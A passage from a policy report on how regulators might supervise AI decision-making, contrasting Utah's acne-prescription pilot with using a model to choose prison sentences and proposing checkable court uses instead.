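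Utah's draft would treat whoever controls an AI system that acts before review as a health care provider, so patients could sue them for malpractice. This would move part of the cost of errors from patients to companies, which could buy insurance against it. Their insurers would then have their own reason to find out how often the AI was wrong.

Limits can also depend on demonstrated results, as the stages of the acne pilot partly do. This approach is closest to what made insurance formulas trustworthy, but it works only where someone can check the results. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A model's success with mathematics or code is therefore weak evidence that it would choose good prison sentences.

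Regulators could combine these approaches, using domains to decide which systems to examine, roles to decide who answers for mistakes, and results to decide when to loosen supervision. If nobody can check the results, regulators should not loosen supervision just because time has passed without complaints.

### Acne creams and prison sentences

The five conditions from the start of the report separate Utah's acne pilot from a more open-ended use, in which a general model would read a criminal case file and choose the sentence:

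| Condition | Prescribing acne cream | Choosing a prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Tested accuracy | Partly: clinicians usually agree, but results for patients are still to come | Testers can compare the model only with past sentences or with forecasts of reoffending |
| An agreed target | Clearer skin without side effects | None, because people disagree about the aims of punishment |
| Errors that come to light | Patients can usually see whether the cream works | No later event shows what the right sentence was |
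| Errors that can be absorbed | Mostly, and the company remains liable | No, because the person loses months or years |
| Consent or a chance to contest | Patients sign up and can see a doctor instead | Defendants cannot leave, and an appeal helps only if they can challenge the model's reasons |

The acne pilot meets most of the conditions and could meet the first if Utah collects the right data. A more capable model would do little to strengthen the case for algorithmic sentencing. It might forecast reoffending better, but people would still disagree about the purpose of punishment, and a mistake would still harm the defendant.

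A court could use the same model for smaller tasks whose results people can check. The model could flag convictions in a defendant's file that may belong to someone else with the same name, or predict which defendants will miss a hearing so that the court can offer them a ride. The court would find out whether a flagged conviction was a mix-up, and an experiment could show whether the rides helped.
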